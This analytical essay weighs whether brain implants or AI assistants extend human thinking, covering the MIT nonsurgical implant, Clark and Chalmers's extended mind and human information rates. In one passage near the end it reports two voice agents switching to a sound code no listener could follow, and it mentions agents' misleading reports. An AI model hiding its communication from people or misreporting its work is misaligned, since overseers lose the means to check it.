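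The best evidence that electronics can enter the brain through the blood comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation*, Yadav, Lee and colleagues (2025) made solar cells 10 micrometres wide and about 0.2 micrometres thick and bonded them to monocytes, a type of white blood cell that travels to inflamed tissue and can cross the blood-brain barrier. Marblestone and colleagues had suggested immune cells as carriers twelve years earlier.

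The researchers injected two million of the hybrids into a vein in each mouse. About 14,000 devices, or 0.7%, reached the brain and gathered at a spot deep inside it that the researchers had inflamed by injecting a bacterial toxin. Almost none arrived when the researchers injected the devices without cells or did not inflame the brain.

Near-infrared light then powered the devices, which made nearby neurons fire. Yadav and colleagues found 318 cells per square millimetre with a chemical marker of activity in the treated mice, compared with 73 to 108 in the comparison groups. The effect faded within a few tens of micrometres of the target, whereas earlier injected devices had stimulated large parts of the brain. Blood tests, behaviour and organs looked normal. Devices placed directly in the brain were still there six months later with no sign of toxicity, but only two mice were checked then.

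The MIT method addresses many of the problems Linden lists, at least in mice. Light powers the device, and the living cell hides it from the immune system and carries it across the blood-brain barrier. But the method relies on inflammation, which a healthy neocortex should not have. Deblina Sarkar, who leads the laboratory, hopes to engineer cells that find other targets, according to MIT News' *New therapeutic brain implants could defy the need for surgery*.

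The devices also only stimulate neurons. Yadav and colleagues want to add sensors powered by the same light, but each device produced only about half a nanowatt from light shone through a mouse's brain and skull. Marblestone and colleagues put the minimum for an amplifier that can detect spikes at 60 nanowatts, about 120 times as much. Sarkar's laboratory is working on a magnetic power source. The antenna listed in MIT Media Lab's *Nano-Implants for Wireless Brain Interfacing* is just under half a millimetre across, about 50 times as wide as the solar cells.

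The 14,000 devices all respond to the same light, so they don't provide 14,000 separate channels. The researchers made a second version that responds to a different colour, which would allow two groups to work independently, but a message to the neocortex would need far more groups.

Scaling up delivery would be hard too. At a success rate of 0.7%, getting one device to each of Kurzweil's 300 million modules would require injecting about 43 billion hybrids, while a person's blood contains only a few billion monocytes. The rate could improve, and more devices might reach a large target than reached one small spot.

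### What AI could speed up

Kurzweil expects AI to solve many of these problems. He has been right about the pace of AI when most experts were not, and AI may well help here. The most useful discovery might be a material for a new kind of transistor that runs at a much lower voltage. The energy a transistor uses rises with the square of its voltage, so one that ran at a thousandth of a volt instead of one volt would use a millionth of the energy. That would cut the 4.3 million watts in the table to about four and remove the worst of the heat problem.

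But AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Checking a nanorobot means building it and putting it into an animal. The MIT team worked for more than six years to get its results in mice. Getting the devices to work after they were removed from the silicon wafer they were made on took over a year, and finding a way across the blood-brain barrier took about four. AI might have suggested immune cells sooner, but the team would still have had to make the hybrids, inject the mice and wait six months to see whether the devices did any harm.

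A simple formula shows how much time faster research would save:

T = L / s + C

Here L is the years of laboratory work, s is how many times faster AI makes it, and C is the years of human trials and review. Suppose L is six years, as at MIT, and C is 6.5, the time Neuralink would take from its first FDA permission to an approval at the end of 2029. Without AI, the total is 12.5 years. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, the total would fall to 7.1 years, and even if that work took no time, the total would still be 6.5 years.

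AI could also shorten the trials by choosing better candidates and detecting side effects earlier. Regulators can move quickly too, as when they authorised Covid vaccines within a year. But the pandemic was an emergency, and tens of thousands of volunteers could join a trial at once. A healthy person who wants a faster link to a computer can wait, and regulators have little reason to hurry with a device that may stay in the brain for life.

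If the laboratory work began in 2029, when Kurzweil expects human-level AI, the tenfold speed-up would lead to an approved device in about 2036. That would be within the decade he forecast, but the six years of work at MIT produced a device that only stimulates inflamed tissue, and one that linked the neocortex to the cloud would need much more. Sarkar's team hopes to start human trials by late 2028 through a start-up, Cahira Technologies. If the team then took as long as Neuralink, it would have a treatment for patients in about 2035.

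## Otto's notebook, the smartphone and the AI assistant

Implants, ultrasound and nanorobots are all ways of getting a computer's signals through the skull. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argued that objects outside the body can be literal parts of a person's thinking, provided the person relies on them in the right way. They listed their names in order of how firmly they believed this, with Clark first, according to a footnote. If they are right, people merged with their tools long ago, and a direct link to the brain would only change how the two are connected.

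The first example in "The Extended Mind" is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine a shape turned on its side or press a button that turns it on the screen. Choosing and making a quarter turn with the button takes about 300 milliseconds, while imagining one takes about 1,000. Players also use the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so they work out the answer on the screen instead of in their heads.

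Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the computer does. Most people would call the implant's work part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that the button sets off the same computation, so it shouldn't matter that the computation happens outside the head. Clark later named the general rule the parity principle: a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if everybody would call it thinking if it happened inside.

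### Otto and Inga

Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the exhibition too, remembers the address and walks there.

Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, because it was in her memory, ready to use. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the address in his notebook was just as ready to use and led him to the same place. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs about the museum even though their brains are the same.

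The usual objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address when he reads it. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark answers that one could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory, and then consults it. Nobody describes her that way, because the extra belief explains nothing. Clark thinks the same is true of Otto, who uses his notebook without thinking about it, as Inga uses her memory.

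Not everything a person looks up counts as an extension of thought. Clark and Chalmers point to four features of Otto's notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, he can easily get at the information, and he automatically accepts what he reads there. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, which is why he wrote it down.

### A phone, a search engine and an AI assistant

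Applied to the tools people use today, the four conditions give mixed results.

| Condition | A phone's contact list | A search engine | An AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user rarely acts without it | Yes | For some questions | Only for heavy users |
| It is easy to consult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user trusts it automatically | Yes | Sometimes | Not if the user is careful |
| The user accepted the information earlier | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |

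A phone's contact list serves its owner as well as the notebook serves Otto. Most people no longer know their friends' numbers, and they tap a name without wondering whether the number is right. A flat battery doesn't change this, because Otto can't read his notebook in the dark and Inga can't recall an address while asleep. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Extended Cognition* (2019) introduces the thesis as a literal reading of the idea that your mind is "on" your smartphone. Chalmers had owned an iPhone for a month when he wrote, in the foreword to one of Clark's books, "The iPhone is part of my mind already."

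A phone's map is a harder case because drivers follow its directions without question but never accepted them beforehand. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether prior acceptance was necessary, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing, and Clark left that condition out when he restated the list in *Memento's Revenge*. On his shorter list, the map would count as part of the mind of someone who always drives with it.

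In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts", except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Ordinary phone owners are now that reliant and skilled, but trust is still a problem. Clark ruled out mobile access to Google in *Memento's Revenge* because people don't automatically accept what it finds. People do hesitate over medical advice from an unfamiliar website, but most act on the first result for a shop's opening hours. Clark and Chalmers accepted that some cases would have no definite answer, and a search engine is probably one of them.

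An AI assistant is easy to consult, and some people consult one often. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a Pew survey in which 31% of American adults said they interact with AI several times a day. Otto uses his notebook much more often than that, checking it before almost anything he does.

Trust is again the difficulty. Otto does not fact-check his notebook, but a sensible person checks an assistant's answers, because they can be wrong while sounding certain. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used chatbot is "consulted, not extended". Oddly, this means that a user who believes everything the assistant produces meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions for an extended mind better than one who checks its sources.

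One solution is to require less trust. *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes conditions under which an assistant counts as a "cognitive partner", and requires only that people build on its output without complete independent verification. This is similar to how people treat their own memories. Someone who remembers locking the door may still go back to check before a long holiday, and Clark asked only for "more-or-less" automatic acceptance. But a person who reads an assistant's work closely enough to find its mistakes treats it much as an editor treats a writer, and few would say that a writer is part of the editor's mind.

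An assistant that searches the user's own notes is closer to Otto's notebook, because the user accepted those notes when writing them. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Paul Smart, Robert Clowes and Andy Clark (2025) describe a similar system they built from 58 of Clark's publications. For each question, a program found the most relevant passages and gave them to an OpenAI language model, which wrote a reply in Clark's voice. If Clark used the system himself, he would already have accepted the passages but not the replies, because their wording was new.

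Smart and colleagues asked a different question, whether the store of passages was part of the chatbot's mind, and decided that it was not. One reason was that the language model could answer many of the questions without the store. The other was that a separate program started each search, whereas Otto decides for himself to open his notebook. The second reason also matters for people who use AI assistants. Someone who asks an assistant for a date is acting as Otto does, but this isn't true when the assistant interrupts with a suggestion, because the person did not choose to look anything up.

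### Connected to a mind, or part of one

The best-known objection to the thesis is that something can be connected to a person's thinking without being part of it. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring the second from the first, and they illustrate the mistake with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. Nerves connect to muscles and make them contract, but they are not part of the muscles. In the same way, Otto's constant use of his notebook shows that it is closely connected to his thinking, but not that it is part of his thinking. Otherwise, they argue, a rock that someone always carried, used and trusted would be part of that person's memory.

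The rock is a weak example because, unlike Otto's notebook, it doesn't contain a museum's address that someone can read. Clark and Chalmers's argument rests on the notebook doing for Otto what memory does for Inga. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but they think it leaves a good question about when a tightly connected system thinks as a whole. They answer that it does so only if the whole system takes responsibility for what it means. A notebook can't do that alone, and it is hard to see what it would add to the responsibility Otto already takes.

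Adams and Aizawa have a second argument that is harder to answer. The word "dog" means dog because English speakers use it that way, but a thought about a dog does not get its meaning from any agreement. They believe that a process must involve this underived kind of meaning to count as thinking. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the same point in *Where is my mind*, a review in the London Review of Books. He wrote that the entries in Otto's notebook mean something only because Otto meant something when he made them.

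Clark replies that not every part of a thought process needs underived meaning. A person can solve a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles, and the overlap stands for shared members only by convention. He also imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them back later, which everyone would call memory. Adams and Aizawa answer that a picture in the head need not get its meaning the way a drawing on paper does, even if the drawing came first. Settling this would require an agreed theory of what makes a process mental, and Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology doesn't have one.

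Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is out of date. They argued that brains could use language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive a car, while consumer electronics could not, because the two process information differently. Machines now do all three. They may still process information differently from brains, as the argument requires, but these abilities are no longer evidence of that difference.

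### Leaning on the world without spreading into it

Robert Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, accepts that people depend on their surroundings far more than psychologists used to assume. Suppose you are alone in a room with your best friend. To turn and speak to your friend, you can just look for something that moves, without comparing everything in the room with a detailed mental picture of a face. The room makes the problem easier, but you still solve it in your head. Rupert calls this view embedded cognition and treats it as a rival to extended cognition.

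Rupert adds that something can be needed to explain an event without being part of it. A historian can't fully explain Germany's invasion of Poland without studying the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Similarly, a psychologist explaining how Otto reaches the museum must mention the notebook but can still place all of Otto's thinking inside Otto. If both views explain the same facts, he says, scientists should prefer the one that changes less.

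Clark and Chalmers claim that their explanation is simpler because it treats Otto and Inga alike. Fodor replies that the cases differ because Otto has to remember that he has a notebook before he can open it. Inga does not have to remember that she has a memory. If she did, she would need another memory to remember that one, and so on without end.

Rupert's objection is the most persuasive of these because it needs no theory of meaning and the embedded view seems able to explain everything Otto does. But it gives little support to the idea that real enhancement must wait for an implant. Rupert disagrees with Clark about where the thinking happens, but he agrees that good external aids let people do things they could not do without them.

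### An assistant that does its own reasoning

A notebook contains only what its owner put in it, whereas an AI assistant reasons, makes its own mistakes and writes sentences its user has never thought of. In these respects the assistant is more like a colleague than a notebook. In his trust condition, Clark contrasts the notebook with "the opinions of other people", which a listener normally weighs before accepting.

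Clark and Chalmers allowed that one person's mind could extend into another's. They quote a newspaper story about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name. His wife Nell rarely forgot one, and at 36 consecutive national championship gatherings she supplied the names of the people they met. So an assistant's ability to reason does not rule it out as part of its user's mind. But if Nell had also chosen his players and worked out his tactics, most people would say that she was coaching the team.

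The same distinction applies to uses of an AI assistant. *The extended hollowed mind* argues that comparing an assistant to a calculator is fair when the assistant carries out a set procedure or retrieves a fact, but misleading when it weighs evidence and builds an argument. *Doom Researching* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who can use AI to convert a unit, to summarise unread papers, or to decide which questions matter and what to conclude. Converting a unit leaves the researcher's judgement intact, but a researcher who lets AI choose the questions and draw the conclusion has only put their name to it.

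Many cases fall between these uses. A writer may give an assistant a rough idea, dislike the first draft, borrow one phrase from the second and end up with an argument that neither draft contained. Xabier Barandiaran and Marta Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for work like this, which the person only partly intends. The extended mind thesis was designed for stored beliefs and explains less about a thought that forms during the exchange.

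According to *Doom Researching*, Clark argues in a 2025 paper on generative AI that AI systems can in principle be parts of a person's mind, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", or habits of checking that delegating to AI improves their own thinking. This advice is sensible but in tension with his earlier condition that people should accept information from the resource without much scrutiny. A person could satisfy both by first testing an assistant on questions they can answer, learning where it is reliable, and then trusting it on those subjects as Otto trusts his notebook. But a company can replace the model behind the assistant overnight, and the user would then have to start testing again.

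*Shifting boundaries, extended minds* recounts a similar worry from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, that Otto could drop the notebook in a puddle or an enemy could write false entries in it. Clark and Chalmers had already answered that brains are vulnerable too, since a surgeon might tamper with Inga's memory or she might have too much to drink. Sterelny later softened his objection. The objection has more force against an AI assistant, because the company that runs it can change or withdraw it at any time and may have commercial reasons to do so.

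Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further than Clark and argue that designers should treat AI as part of the user's self. They want people to keep setting goals and judging values while AI does the large-scale searching and calculating. They also warn against "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over their judgement without noticing. Their division of labour is a good way to work with an assistant, but it would be equally good advice for working with a human expert, so it doesn't show that the assistant has become part of the user.

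For now, the thesis is plausible for a contact list but doubtful for an AI assistant. An assistant is most like a notebook when it returns the user's own information, but it is so useful because it can reason, which makes it more like another person.

### A tool can help without being part of the mind

Tools can help people do more whether or not the tools are parts of the mind. Clark and Chalmers use the example of long multiplication with pen and paper. Most people can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads but can do it on paper, whether the paper is part of their thinking or an aid to it.

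A tool can be part of someone's mind without helping them. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the wrong address in the twin's notebook is part of his mind, and it sends him to the wrong street. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) uses Otto's case to explain "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions while talking to chatbots, and treats the delusions as spread across the person and the machine. A chatbot that someone trusted completely could meet the conditions for extending their mind while making their thinking much worse.

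The case against needing a direct brain link therefore rests on the practical claim, which experiments can test. Several have found that AI improves people's performance while they use it, and some suggest that it weakens their unaided skills.

The philosophical claim matters more for ethics and law. Clark and Chalmers thought that interfering with a person's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Stealing Otto's notebook would then be more like injuring him than like ordinary theft. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies this to chatbots, arguing that restricting a system that has become part of how a user thinks also restricts the user's thinking.

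### Kurzweil's "brain extenders"

Kurzweil accepts a version of the extended mind. In 2013, before he told O'Keefe that a direct link would come in the 2030s, he said that "we have brain extenders already", though most are not physically connected. He called smartphones "very literally brain extenders" because anyone with one can reach nearly all human knowledge with a few keystrokes.

He also expected people to lose some skills. In O'Keefe's interview he recalled people worrying, when he was in college, that children with calculators would not learn arithmetic, and said this had come true for long division. He didn't mind, because the calculators had not gone away. He argued that people are much more intelligent with their devices, as long as you count the devices "as part of who we are". This is the parity principle in everyday language, and like Clark and Chalmers, he defended it by saying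 that the tool is always there.

If a phone already extends the brain, a direct link would move information faster and with less effort, but people would already have joined with machines. Clark and Chalmers make a related point with Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory has only a poor connection to the rest of her brain. Lucy remembers less efficiently than Inga, but she still knows where the museum is. On their view, a slow link is enough for knowledge unless it is so bad that she struggles to retrieve anything. In the Tetris example, pressing the button saves about 700 milliseconds over imagining the turn, and an implant as fast as the computer could save at most another 200.

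Kurzweil would say that this understates what the implant would do, because he expects extra neocortex to change the quality of thought. He told O'Keefe that the last big expansion of the neocortex gave humans language, art and science, and that the next would bring another leap. In his view, a phone does not do this because it leaves the brain with the same 300 million modules. But he also pointed out that the interesting work a phone does happens in the cloud, so someone who asks an AI assistant a hard question is already using a great deal of outside computing for a few seconds. To improve on that, the implant would have to let the person take part in the reasoning that produced the answer, and no device can yet write anything of that kind into the brain.

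An implant that fetched answers from the internet would bring in the same mixture of good and bad information as a phone, so putting the connection inside the skull would not solve the problem of trust either. Clark counted an implant as part of the mind and mobile Google as outside it, but his implant only rotated shapes, which it could do reliably. An internet implant's answers might also be harder to question, because the user would no longer see a screen and know where they had come from. Clark and Chalmers quote a 1992 science fiction novel, *China Mountain Zhang*, in which Zhang has just connected to a computer system. He wonders what time it is, and the answer appears. He then asks, "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?"

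## Whether the connection or the thinking is the slow step

Elon Musk and Ray Kurzweil both want a link to computers as quick as Zhang's. Musk fears that slow output will leave people behind AI. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes his 2018 remarks that "We have a bandwidth problem" and "You just can't communicate through your fingers." He said Neuralink's purpose was a link fast enough for people to be "symbiotic with AI". Kurzweil told Science Friday that phones are "a little slow" and that he would like thoughts to appear in the brain "without having to wait to type things in" (*‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, 2024).

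The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people can get most of the benefits of a brain implant through their eyes, ears and hands, at far less risk than surgery. The retina alone sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex specialises in extracting meaning from them. A cable that delivered more data would not make anyone think faster, because the rest of the brain would still have to make sense of it.

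Bostrom's point about the retina concerns input, while Musk complains about output, so the speed of the eye does not show that fingers are fast enough. Settling that would require measuring how quickly people handle information when their fingers have little to do.

### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, collected measurements of this kind from laboratories, typing tests, games and memory contests. For each task, they asked how many different actions a person could have taken in the time, ignoring differences that don't affect the result, such as pressing the right key a millisecond late. They converted the number of options to bits and divided by the time.

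| Task | Bits | Seconds | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing 120 words of English | 600 | 60 | 10 |
| Speaking 160 words of English | 800 | 60 | 13 |
| Memorising 1,467 random binary digits | 1,467 | 300 | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a scrambled Rubik's cube | 65 | 5.5 | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards | 226 | 12.74 | 17.7 |

The first two rows use Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements and the pack of cards about 2²²⁶, so a person who takes in the whole arrangement receives about 65 bits from the cube or 226 from the cards.

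The last three rows matter most for Musk's argument because they hardly depend on fast hands. Tommy Cherry, an American teenager, studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in about seven more. If his hands had been the slow part, he should have memorized the cube in much less time than he took to turn it. Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that neither the fingers nor the larynx is "a tight bottleneck".

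Cherry had to memorise the cube, so his speed may reflect the limits of short-term memory. The card contest is some evidence against this. Contestants had to remember the pack until five minutes after they first saw it, much longer than Cherry had to remember his cube, yet the record holder took in information faster than Cherry. But all three tasks involve memory, and nobody has found a good way to measure perception without it.

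Ten bits per second is a loose average. Zheng and Meister's list includes 28 to 45 for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech. The speech figure comes from a study of 17 languages, and they consider it too high because it leaves in much of the redundancy of language. Their figure of about 7 for Tetris looks too low. A piece can land in at most 36 ways, or 5.2 bits, and the best players place three or four pieces a second, so the upper limit should be 16 to 21 bits per second. They seem to have multiplied the 36 options by the number of pieces before taking the logarithm. A range of roughly 5 to 50 describes the evidence better than a single number, but even 50 is tiny compared with what the senses take in.

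Each of the eye's 6 million cone cells, which detect colour and detail, can transmit about 270 bits per second, which adds up to 1.6 billion for the whole eye. Zheng and Meister calculate that this is about 100 million times the 10 bits per second a person uses. The ratio is lower at the optic nerve, whose capacity they estimate at 100 million bits per second or less. Another estimate, close to Bostrom's, is 10 million. Much of what the cones detect is repetitive, because neighbouring points in a scene usually look alike. The New York Times (2024) notes that streaming a high-definition video takes about 5 million bits per second. Still, the eye delivers at least hundreds of thousands of times more information than a person can act on, which supports Bostrom's view of input.

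### What the estimate leaves out

"The brain works at more than 10 bits per second", a reply by Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. According to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), the limit of 10 bits per second seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. Someone who trips on a kerb adjusts dozens of muscles before noticing the kerb. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics similarly estimates that just describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second.

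This objection is correct but doesn't help Musk much. Signals about balance and grip would help a paralysed person control a robotic arm, which is a good reason to build implants with many channels, but they would not help a healthy person ask an AI a question. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting unconscious signals would give a "vastly higher" rate, but that he found Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Angle, whose company is developing a high-bandwidth implant, also accepts that their estimate seems to overturn the idea that input and output limit people.

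A more serious gap is that nobody has measured thought directly. Every figure in the table comes from something a person did, and a faster stream of plans might run unseen behind it. Jiang leaves this open, but Zheng and Meister think the impression of such a stream is an illusion, which they name after Musk. They argue that a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if all of them were already there, but they come one at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves in sequence. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that his brain would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits per second.

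Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. His caution is appropriate because nobody knows what causes the limit. But Musk's case depends on inner thought being fast, and the evidence for that is mostly that people feel their thoughts are fast.

Musk is partly right about fingers, because most people can think of words faster than they can type them. Zheng and Meister's typist is an expert, whereas the 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times, which is only about 4 bits per second. But people can also speak at about 12 bits per second, and a microphone costs very little.

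### Where the time goes

Suppose someone types a 30-word request to an AI assistant at 40 words a minute and reads a 300-word answer at 240, close to the 238 that Xie and Alanwar give for non-fiction. The time for the exchange is

T = w / s + r / v

where w is the number of words sent, s the speed of sending, r the number of words read and v the speed of reading. Typing takes 45 seconds and reading takes 75, two minutes in all. A perfect implant that sent the request instantly would leave the 75 seconds of reading.

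| How the user sends the request | Sending (seconds) | Reading (seconds) | Total (seconds) | How much faster instant sending would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing at 40 words a minute | 45 | 75 | 120 | 1.6 times |
| Harrell's speech implant at 56 | 32 | 75 | 107 | 1.43 times |
| Dictation at 150 | 12 | 75 | 87 | 1.16 times |
| Instant sending | 0 | 75 | 75 | – |

Dictation already provides most of the gain over typing. A perfect implant would save another 12 seconds, but the best speech implant in use today is slower than talking. The table leaves out the time the user takes to decide what to ask. If that takes a minute, the speedup from instant sending falls from 1.6 times to 1.33 times compared with typing, and from 1.16 times to 1.09 times compared with dictation.

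The speedup depends on the length of the answer. For a 10-word command with a 10-word reply, typing takes 15 seconds and reading takes 2.5, so instant sending makes the exchange seven times faster than typing and 2.6 times faster than dictation. Someone who gives hundreds of short commands a day would benefit, as would someone who needs to be silent in a meeting or on a train. These are real advantages, but they make devices easier to control without changing how well the person thinks.

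To save much more time on the long answer, the link would have to shorten the reading, which is hard. Speed readers can skim at up to 700 words a minute, which would cut the 75 seconds to 26, but Zheng and Meister point out that their comprehension suffers. Since the eye can move over text faster than the reader can understand it, most of the delay must come from understanding. A device that wrote sentences straight into the brain, which nobody can yet build, would probably have the same delay unless it also did the understanding.

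### When the assistant works for hours

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without supervision, can now do hours of work from a short instruction. If an agent spends two hours on the 30-word request, sending the request instantly cuts the total time from 122 minutes to a little over 121, a reduction of 0.6%.

Musk's supporters have a good reply to this. A person can run many agents at once and do something else while they work, so the scarce resource is the person's attention. Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, proposes measuring collaboration with agents this way:

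L = H / (planning + interruptions + review)

H is the human work the agent replaces, and the terms in the denominator are the time a person spends giving instructions, answering the agent's questions and checking the result. Loosmore argues that interruptions shrink as the agent learns more about the user's work, and that other AI systems can take over the checking. Only the time spent giving instructions remains, because every new task contains something the agent could not have known. In that limit, how fast a person can pass on new information sets the ceiling for a single task.

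In a hypothetical but plausible example, an agent does a job that would take a person eight hours. The instructions are 300 words long, the agent asks no questions, and the person spends half an hour checking the result.

| How the user gives the instructions | Instructions (minutes) | L with 30 minutes of checking | L with no checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing at 40 words a minute | 7.5 | 12.8 | 64 |
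| Dictation at 150 | 2 | 15 | 240 |
| Instant sending | 0 | 16 | No limit |

While people check the work, an implant has almost no advantage over dictation. As they stop checking, how fast they can send information matters more, and this is the strongest argument for Musk's position.

The "no limit" is unrealistic, however, because it assumes that the person has already chosen the 300 words. At one bit per character, they contain about 1,500 bits. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, choosing them would take two and a half minutes, slightly longer than dictating them. On that estimate, speech is already about as fast as people can decide what they want. Loosmore also notes that a person needs to plan a recurring task only once, however many times the agent repeats it, so planning better may help more than sending instructions faster.

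An implant might also help by picking up information the user never decides to send. Jiang compares a high-bandwidth implant to a side channel, the computer security term for a source of information that a device leaks while doing something else. The implant might detect what the user is paying attention to, whether they have noticed a mistake, or whether they are tired. An agent with this information might need fewer instructions. But an agent can already learn a great deal from its user's files, messages and calendar, and nobody has yet shown that brain signals would add much. The user would also have to trust the company that receives the signals.

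### More neocortex instead of faster messages

Kurzweil's best answer to this is that he mainly wants better thinking, not faster messages. He told Science Friday that "we have a limited size for our brain", which keeps people from getting smarter. He said that connecting to the cloud would give them "much deeper thoughts" and that thinking would feel the same as it does now.

Bits per second measure how fast someone chooses, not how well, so they can't refute the idea that extra neocortex would improve thinking. A beginner and a grandmaster who each pick one of 32 legal chess moves both produce 5 bits. If extra neocortex turned the beginner into a grandmaster, the figure would still be 5 bits.

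The best evidence for Kurzweil comes from the blogger mdserruya, a critic of consumer implants. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya points out that bonobos and humans have much the same capacity for input and output. Since humans can do far more with it, the difference must lie in the processing between them. That undermines Musk's argument, but Kurzweil would expect it, because humans have much more neocortex than bonobos.

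One of the three assumptions Kurzweil still has to make is that the brain's size is what limits it. Zheng and Meister doubt this, since the brain already seems to have far more neurons than slow, serial thought requires. A model of 2,000 simulated neurons can reproduce many features of simple decisions, and an artificial network of 650,000 can sort photographs into a thousand categories. The human prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and decisions, has about a billion neurons but still works on one problem at a time, and nobody knows why. If the cause is the way the brain organises its work, more neurons might not help. Jiang adds that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold during evolution while their rhythms kept about the same speed, so a larger neocortex might think more deeply without thinking any faster.

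Kurzweil also assumes that a link could carry the data exchanged in thinking, which is far more than messages require. The two halves of a normal neocortex communicate through about 200 million nerve fibres. If each carries the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for a typical cortical neuron, the total is up to 2 billion bits per second. At the same rate per channel, Neuralink's 1,024 channels would carry about 10,000 bits per second, some 200,000 times less. An extension in the cloud might need less capacity than the two halves use, but over a low-capacity link a person would receive its conclusions, much as they do from a phone.

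Kurzweil also assumes that the person's own neocortex would learn to use the new part. No experiment has come close to testing this, since today's implants can produce little more than simple sensations.

Bostrom's argument gives a reason to doubt that the result would be worth the surgery even if all three assumptions held. He wrote that making use of much more data would require upgrading almost all of the brain, and that a device that could do that much of the brain's work would be a human-level AI. Such an AI could run just as well on a computer outside the skull. Kurzweil himself expects people to have such a computer before the link to the cloud becomes available.

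Kurzweil could reply that he wants the thinking to be his own. A person who reads a proof that an AI wrote may be able to check each step without seeing how anyone could have thought of it. Someone whose extended neocortex found the proof might understand that too. This would be a benefit no phone can provide, but it is also the part of the forecast with the least evidence behind it.

### Whether a link would keep people in step with AI

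Musk wants the link so that people are not left behind, but a faster connection is a one-time improvement, while AI keeps improving. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every 16 months, the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.6-fold in about 11 months, which would match the gain from replacing typing with instant sending. The gain over dictation would match about three and a half months of progress. Even if implants made people communicate ten times faster, computing power per dollar would grow by the same factor in four and a half years.

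Machines also don't need to work at human speed. Zheng and Meister note that when AI programs play people at the strategy game StarCraft, the organisers have to limit the programs to a human rate of action. Xie and Alanwar describe a 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents speaking English identified each other as AI and switched to a modem-like sound code that no listener could follow. If a person with an implant had to approve each step of such an exchange, the agents would spend nearly all their time waiting.

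The merger Kurzweil forecasts would avoid the wait by moving most of the thinking into the cloud. By his figures, the original brain would supply less than 0.1% of total capacity in the 2030s and less than 0.0001% by 2045. The combined mind could keep pace with AI because it would be almost entirely AI. Whether the person had kept pace would depend on whether the biological part still chose the combined mind's goals.

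People who use external tools also can't take in everything the tools produce. Someone who read at 240 words a minute for eight hours would get through about 115,000 words, and a team of agents can write far more than that in a day. The reader has to rely on summaries, as the head of a large company does. Company heads talk no faster than their employees, but they stay in charge because the employees follow instructions and report honestly, and because somebody checks that they do. A person directing AI needs the same things, and a faster link would not supply them, since a brain implant would deliver an agent's misleading report as quickly as an accurate one.

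## What experiments show about thinking with AI tools

People who direct AI have to judge its output, and they may lose that skill if they rely on AI too much. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for relying on an outside aid to reduce mental work. If such aids extend thought, people should do better with them. Researchers can test this by measuring how people do with the tool, how they do after losing it, and whether the person and the tool together do better than the tool alone. Most experiments measure only one or two of these, and the results often conflict.

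### Remembering less of what a computer has saved

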